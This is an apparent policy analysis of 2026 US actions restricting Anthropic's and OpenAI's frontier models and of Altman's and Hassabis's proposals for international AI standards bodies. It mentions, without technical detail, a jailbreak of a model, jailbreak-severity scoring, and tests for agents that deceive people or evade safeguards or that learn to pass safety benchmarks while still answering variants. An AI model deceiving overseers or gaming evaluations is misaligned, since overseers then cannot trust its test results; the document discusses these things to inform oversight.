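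Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Other security specialists wrote to the administration that leading rival models had the same weakness. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but Lutnick gave no technical findings in his letter. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw a widely used product.

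Officials may also have worried, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. An export restriction makes more sense as a response to that concern than to a jailbreak, which Americans could exploit too.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

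Export control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

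The legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies.

It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic can open the model's weights, that is probably a release. A customer in Toronto who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

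The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on a very large number of its answers. This would probably not be enough, according to Harvard Law Review. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. But that would not obviously justify banning all foreign use, including harmless questions. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. Anthropic, facing possible criminal penalties,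 had obeyed the directive within hours, so it took effect regardless of whether it was lawful. Another company challenged it in court on 23 June.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Nobody had published the conditions for lifting the restriction. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he would use to restore access, how long that would take, who would decide, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

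Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's testing office (CAISI) and the National Security Agency told the company its changes were not good enough. The Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the talks. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists, and the agency heads gradually gave their approval.

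On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable returned worldwide the next day.

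In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to a weaker model. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The government had restricted the model over supposed weaknesses in the old safeguards, but Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new ones and considered them extraordinarily strong.

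Part of the trouble was that developers and officials had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

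According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure because other public models could do the same things. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks many hacking abilities at once, would score much higher on the first two measures. A source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. Even if it had not, it would have given the two sides something more specific to discuss than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

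### The G7 lunch at Évian

With the models still offline, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis joined President Trump and other leaders for a working lunch on 17 June at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on controlled access to frontier models, trade in chips without China, and work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Hassabis suggested a technical standards body supported by the leading AI companies.

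Altman told the leaders that AI companies should not shape the technology's future alone. Newsday (2026) reported that he asked for an "international forum" that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and help governments cooperate.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to people familiar with the talks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that other foreign leaders had also accepted the idea of American leadership on standards. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane described common standards as a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, which explains some of their appeal to governments that had just lost that access. The support was tentative, though, and much of the evidence for it comes from an OpenAI executive. The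 lunch ended without binding commitments.

Several allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share its best AI and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security found it ironic that the administration made Anthropic cut off American allies a week after insisting, in a memorandum, that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the American military depends.

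Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that this was probably a security problem in need of better governance and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the directive also cut off American customers. But a hospital or bank that relies on a model loses it just as suddenly if the cause is a quarrel in Washington. After the summit, Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks, and the G7 Research Group described reports of a US-led coalition built around a "trusted partner" programme.

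### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

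On 26 June OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies. It gave officials the names of prospective customers and received their feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

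OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk under the company's own rules. The strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack but, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, did not build a complete working exploit without human help. A few months earlier, that judgement would have settled whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

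CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. A White House official disputed that the government had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

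That was consistent with the executive order. But OpenAI was negotiating with officials who had just forced a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional. The official denial also hurts any company that objects, because the company has nothing to appeal if the government has made no decision.

### Blocking power without a procedure

By the start of July the government was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary release standards. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Reuters. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks as building on the June order. An announcement seemed possible within a week, but the voluntary accord did not come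 until 29 September.

After the two episodes, opponents of Amodei's proposal could no longer say that only a new law would create a power to block models. The government had blocked one company's models and held back another's without publishing its criteria, setting itself a deadline or offering an appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Fortune that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

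On the night of the directive, Anthropic repeated, in line with its plan, that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The safeguards in its framework would have prevented an open-ended order based on an unexplained finding. CEPA, a think tank, argued that passing a pre-release review gave the developer little assurance, because the government had examined Fable before launch and then shut it down within a day of a corporate complaint.

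People who distrusted regulation could draw the opposite lesson, that the government should have less power. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the crackdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but he also called the directive a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. A new law might not achieve what Amodei wanted, because officials could keep using export controls unless Congress limited those too.

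### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offered some evidence on whether officials would use such a power neutrally. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it typically reserves for firms from countries the United States considers adversaries.

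The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, which is why the courts could reach different results. Anthropic's brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (2026) sets out the early history. A district judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The Washington court refused to pause the other on 8 April, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a product that did not meet its needs.

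In late August the California court ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government told the Washington court that the ruling did not affect the second designation, because the two were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the Washington judges upheld the second designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

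The California ruling is the strongest evidence that officials had used a security power to punish a company for its views. It concerned military procurement, so it does not prove that the June directive had the same motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against it, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But OpenAI got a request and a 13-day preview with some customers, while Anthropic got an order that shut down a product already on sale. The difference could reflect favouritism or the fact that OpenAI had not yet launched, and without published criteria outsiders could not tell which.

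## Altman's plan, early July: a US-led international forum

Sam Altman published his plan in the *Financial Times* while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6 to the public. He proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards for frontier AI and open the technology to countries and companies that followed them. He had suggested such a forum to the G7 leaders two weeks earlier.

Reports differ by a day on when the article appeared. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) gives Wednesday 1 July, while Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, give 2 July. The newspaper probably published it online on 1 July and in print the next day.

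### The forum's three tasks

The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set accepted standards, which Altman had described at the G7 as standards for testing models, and provide "expert and impartial analysis" of what models can do and how risky they are. It would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

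The June dispute over Fable shows why impartial analysis might be useful. A panel of outside experts could have tested the model and told Anthropic, the White House and allied governments how serious the jailbreak was.

The third task is the hardest to interpret because "technology" could mean access to a model over the internet, which a developer can withdraw, or a copy of the model's weights, which it cannot get back. Altman's wording also leaves open who would decide whether a member had followed the rules.

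Some press summaries made the forum sound more powerful than Altman did. *Global rules for artificial intelligence*, a summary on the news site it-daily, described a framework that would "enforce" safety standards and make "compliant technologies" available. Altman wrote of establishing standards, and his condition applies to the forum's members, not to the technology. A forum that gave access only to those who followed the rules would need some way to certify countries and companies, though this is an inference from his proposal.

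Altman was firmer about who should hold authority. In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, he wrote that AI companies develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

### How access would work as leverage

The offer of access was attractive in early July because several governments had just lost theirs. A government that wanted reliable access would join the forum and apply the forum's standards at home. If it later broke the rules, it could lose the models its banks and hospitals had come to depend on.

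Aviation, one of the three models Altman cited, already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards that national authorities apply. The FAA checks whether other countries' authorities meet them. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. Governments take the checks seriously because their airlines want to fly there.

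Access to AI gives the United States similar leverage only while other countries cannot get comparable models elsewhere. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier. A government that can download a model nearly as good as the American ones has little to lose by staying out of the forum.

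Altman also wanted the forum to "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against the commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs six more weeks of safety work. If only one waits, the other gains six weeks of sales and publicity, so each has a reason to release early, even if both would prefer that neither did. A common standard can solve this problem as long as each company expects the other to follow it.

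Conditional access does little to create that expectation, because a developer doesn't need permission to use its own model. The forum would have to threaten something else, such as the loss of customers in member countries, whose governments would have to restrict products that failed the standards. By 9 September Lehane was calling for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Such an agreement would address racing more directly, but governments would need to know what was happening inside the companies.

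### OpenAI's plan for the United States

Any international standard would need national regulators to apply it. OpenAI had already outlined the American part in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. On 15 July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal legislation would give the international effort a strong foundation.

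OpenAI wants its strictest rules to cover only the most capable models, but it proposes no threshold in computing power, test scores or revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier developers at roughly five and noted that the cost to a growing start-up would depend on where Congress set the threshold. Covered developers would have duties similar to those in the state laws, including public safety frameworks, incident reports and a yearly outside audit. They would assess risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. They would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

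CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would be the main tester. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted choosing a civilian agency with the executive order, which put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluations. OpenAI wants Congress to first make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remained with those safeguards in place.

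Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon. Under the blueprint, this is what follows:

1. CAISI recommends changes, such as stronger filters on biology questions.
2. The developer decides whether to make them.
3. It publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
4. It can then release the model, even if it has rejected the recommendations.

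OpenAI says CAISI should not "approve or block deployments". A developer that released a model despite a poor evaluation would risk bad publicity and, if the model later contributed to severe harm, lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology considered this arrangement workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. It concluded that the "mandatory" evaluation was in practice closer to advice.

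A developer could also release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if only because it lacked staff or computers, so the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest. The House draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget at the time. The institute suggested giving an overstretched agency a limited extension, which seems a better default because it would still prevent an indefinite delay.

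OpenAI would add regular assessments by private organisations that CAISI had certified. These would cover risks that pre-release tests can miss, such as those from powerful models that only a company's own staff use. The institute questioned the need to build a private industry of assessors for about five companies, when government staff might do the work sooner and more independently.

The blueprint's only practical sanction would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. This would punish a developer for skipping the evaluation, but not for releasing a model after a bad result.

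OpenAI also wants legal certainty for developers that share safety information, because competition law can make sharing risky. Sharing could reduce racing, since companies would learn sooner about dangers their rivals had found. The institute warned that companies could also use the arrangement to coordinate their releases and weaken competition. It advised Congress to define narrowly what they could share.

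### From a licensing agency to a forum

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman proposed a much stronger regulator. The agency would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

Later that month, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international watchdog for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Longterm Wiki, they modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The watchdog would have had the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them.

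By July 2024, Altman's emphasis had moved to competition with China. He called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one, according to Axios (2024). He offered another model, ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, in an article that Ma (2024) covered in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*.

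Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in February 2026, when he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changing circumstances, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, discussed new kinds of international coordination and plans for containing dangerous models. In the June blueprint, OpenAI asked federal agencies to study whether such ideas were feasible.

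In May, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body's tasks would include developing safety benchmarks and sharing information about risks. A month later, after the G7 lunch, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman's July wording could include any nation that followed the rules, so it remained unclear whether China would be included.

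Over three years, OpenAI dropped the power to revoke licences from its American plan, and the published outline of the forum did not include a power to inspect. Governments can set up a forum faster than an inspectorate, and the White House had just ruled out licensing under its own order. OpenAI also had much more to lose from a strong regulator than in 2023. Practicality and self-interest probably both contributed to the change.

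### What the nuclear agency can and cannot do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify the declarations. Inspectors visit plants, measure material, take samples, and install cameras and tamper-evident seals.

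Much of the work is accounting. For each part of a plant, the agency compares what should be there with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a store of highly enriched uranium starts the year with 100 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. It receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, which could be a measurement error or residue in the equipment. For comparison, the agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

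If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 countries. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran that December.

The agency cannot force its way into a site or shut one down, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The treaty recognises only the five permanent members as nuclear powers, and it does not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals while the agency was operating.

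This last limitation matters most for Altman's comparison. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agency with the IAEA's exemptions could inspect most of the world but have little authority over the two countries where most of the dangerous work would take place.

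### Why model training is harder to inspect

SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question in Altman's plan, because outsiders see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train models. Computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium in nuclear regulation, because advanced chips are scarce and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

An inspector could therefore estimate how much training a site could do. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months.

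But this gives only an upper limit. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and an inspector outside the building cannot easily tell which. A uranium plant has to account for every kilogram, but a data centre has no such material for an inspector to weigh. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Inspectors would need records from inside the system to find out what the chips had done, and some way to detect false records.

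A thief can also copy a model and leave the original untouched, whereas uranium used in a bomb is missing from its store. More enriched uranium means more possible bombs, but the amount of computing is a much weaker guide to how dangerous a model is. Testing the model would give better evidence, but inspectors with that much access could leak trade secrets or the weights, so companies and governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors from rival countries.

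In its June blueprint, OpenAI treated verification as a long-term project and suggested that the international network of AI safety institutes could develop methods for checking whether agreed safeguards were working. On 23 September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Common tests would make governments' results comparable, but they would not reveal a model that a developer had kept out of the tests.

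Altman also told the Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Testing finished models would not be enough to enforce such a rule, because it would have to apply before training began.

### Should the United States lead?

Chesterman and Hall, who had both served on the UN's AI advisory body, welcomed Altman's forum as better than leaving each country to improvise. But they noted that he never mentioned the United Nations. The omission is odd because two of his three models, the IAEA and the international aviation rules, belong to the UN system. Altman's article appeared days before all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

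Chesterman and Hall proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with members from all over the world. It would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and provide a place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Its tasks are close to the ones Altman gave his forum. Chesterman and Hall disagreed with him mainly about control, because they thought AI too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

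The best reply is that only the US government can compel most of the relevant companies to act. By the UN panel's figures, a body without the United States and China would cover about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. UN processes are also slow, and Tanner and colleagues reported that the Global Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. Chesterman and Hall partly accepted this argument. They thought waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and wanted a coalition of willing countries to start without the two largest powers, which could join later.

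In June the United States cut off its allies' access without consulting them, which weakens the reply. A US-led forum might not protect them from another such decision. To do so, its rules would have to bind the United States too, for example by preventing it from withdrawing access from a member that had complied. Amodei's coalition of democracies has the same problem.

The US government might not want the job either. The White House opposed giving transnational organisations authority over AI standards, partly because Russia and China could influence them, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It was more willing to lead groups of friendly countries. In late June the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, but governments have to do much less to promote growth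 than to follow common safety rules.

In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued again for American leadership. Gizmodo responded by asking whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). If Beijing did not, American developers could still cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep racing.

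### Making the standards binding

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. He was responding to the executives' remarks at the G7, but his argument applies equally to Altman's article.

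Wheeler drew his examples from finance, another of the fields that Altman cited. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial regulators, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

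Altman could answer that his forum has an equivalent of the blacklist, because a country that broke the rules would lose access to frontier models. Losing access could be a serious penalty for countries that depend on American AI. The companies that build the models are more like banks under Basel III, which obey because a national regulator can punish them. OpenAI's blueprint would let the American regulator test a model and publish its concerns, but the developer could release the model anyway.

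## Hassabis's plan, 14 July: an industry-funded standards body

On 14 July, about two weeks after Altman's article appeared, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a private organisation to test frontier models before release. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the organisation. Companies would share their models voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass the organisation's tests before anyone could offer it in the United States.

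Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, within "a few short years". He argues that companies and countries are racing so hard that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that Washington's crackdown on Anthropic in June was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other AI executives and European officials. Only about half of the essay describes the plan, and some of the most important parts get a single clause each.

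### Oversight, board and money

Hassabis calls the organisation a Standards Body and models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

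Hassabis does not say which agency would supervise the Standards Body. Later that week Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal with the SEC in charge. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) explains the seemingly odd choice of a financial regulator to oversee tests for biological weapons: no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That authority concerns the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could use such a body to compel AI developers.

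In the essay, Hassabis gives board seats to independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The essay does not say that independent members would hold a majority, but he said so in the Axios interview. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, serving with people from industry, government and open source.

The interview is also the only source for his plan to have the body running "before year-end". In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies hoped to launch a body by early 2027, but without government oversight.

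Hassabis wants the Standards Body to be able to afford leading researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Industry money would cover this, whereas the government's own testing office, CAISI, was short of funds. But the money also creates a conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Duffy, Nguyen and Tabassi (the latter two both former AI officials at federal agencies), compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them.

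With a single Standards Body, developers could not shop around for a lenient tester, as bond sellers could. But it would have very few funders. If five companies paid equal shares, the budget would fall by a fifth if one withdrew. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year commitments that tie funding to model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its models. They would also keep industry money away from the people who define "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, neutral funders would pay for the standards, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

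### Which models count as frontier-class

Hassabis would use a benchmark threshold to decide which models to cover, whereas Amodei's plan uses a compute threshold along with a company's finances. The Standards Body would choose the benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a model that reached certain scores would be "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its size. All other models would be exempt, and Hassabis gives those from start-ups and universities as examples.

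This approach measures what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, so it would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. But Hassabis does not explain how to combine the scores. Suppose the thresholds are 80% in coding, 70% in biology and 70% in computer security, and a model scores 85%, 50% and 75%. If passing one threshold is enough, the model is frontier-class. If it has to pass all three, it is exempt, even though it may be good at hacking.

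Scores also depend on how testers run the test. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 20% chance of success in one attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it could fall far below a 70% threshold or well above it, depending on the number of attempts. Giving it software tools or more time to reason has a similar effect. The Standards Body would have to specify these conditions, because a developer that wanted an exemption would have a reason to test its model half-heartedly.

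Deciding how to update the thresholds is harder. Raising them as the best models improve would keep the group of Frontier Labs small, but would eventually exempt last year's frontier models, which would be no less dangerous than before. If the thresholds stay fixed, more and more start-ups will fall under the rules. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have today's cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. Thresholds that rose over those 18 months could exempt some of the models he is worried about. It would suit his purpose better if the body set a separate threshold for each danger and raised it only when defences improved.

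### Up to 30 days of testing

A Frontier Lab would share each new model with the Standards Body up to 30 days before release. As in Trump's executive order, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that shared its model two days before launch would still be taking part. At this stage the body could advise the developer but not delay the release.

Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also check whether models working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, try to get around their safeguards or deceive people. Hassabis would also have the body check for good practices, including watermarks that identify AI-generated images and model reasoning written in words that people can read. Readable reasoning makes a harmful plan easier to notice, provided the model writes down what it is actually planning.

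The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security. The laboratories are government research centres whose work includes designing the country's nuclear weapons. A tester without classified knowledge may not be able to tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work.

Nguyen and colleagues say this work would produce secrets, which FINRA's inspections never have. A body with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separating the results from the start into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

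Hassabis also wants Frontier Labs to publish model cards, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. The body would encourage these practices, but he does not say they would ever become compulsory. Because the review comes before release, it would miss models that only a company's own staff use. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to have access to those models too.

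### Keeping the tests ahead of the models

A benchmark loses its value if developers train their models on its questions. This leads to overfitting, in which a model does well on the test but lacks the general ability the test is supposed to measure. In safety testing, a model might learn to refuse the exact questions on the test but still answer slightly different ones. Benchmarks also become saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so the results no longer distinguish between them.

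Hassabis wants the Standards Body to update its evaluations regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace outdated ones. It would begin by consulting the Frontier Labs on their design. Eventually it would create its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. Outside auditors would help carry out the assessments and develop new benchmarks.

Keeping a test secret is hard because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, where the company could record the testers' questions. The Standards Body could run the model on its own computers, but it would then have to guard a copy of the weights as well as the developer does. It could also use each question only once, but that would be expensive for tests that take experts weeks to write. Quarterly renewal is a reasonable compromise, since a leaked test would soon be replaced.

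### A required pass for the American market

Hassabis writes that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the assessment has proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If testers found that a new model gave serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon, the developer could still release it during the voluntary stage, but once the assessment was compulsory, the developer would have to fix the problem before releasing the model in the United States. Hassabis's plan goes further here than Anthropic's published framework, under which a model can go on sale unless an agency acts.

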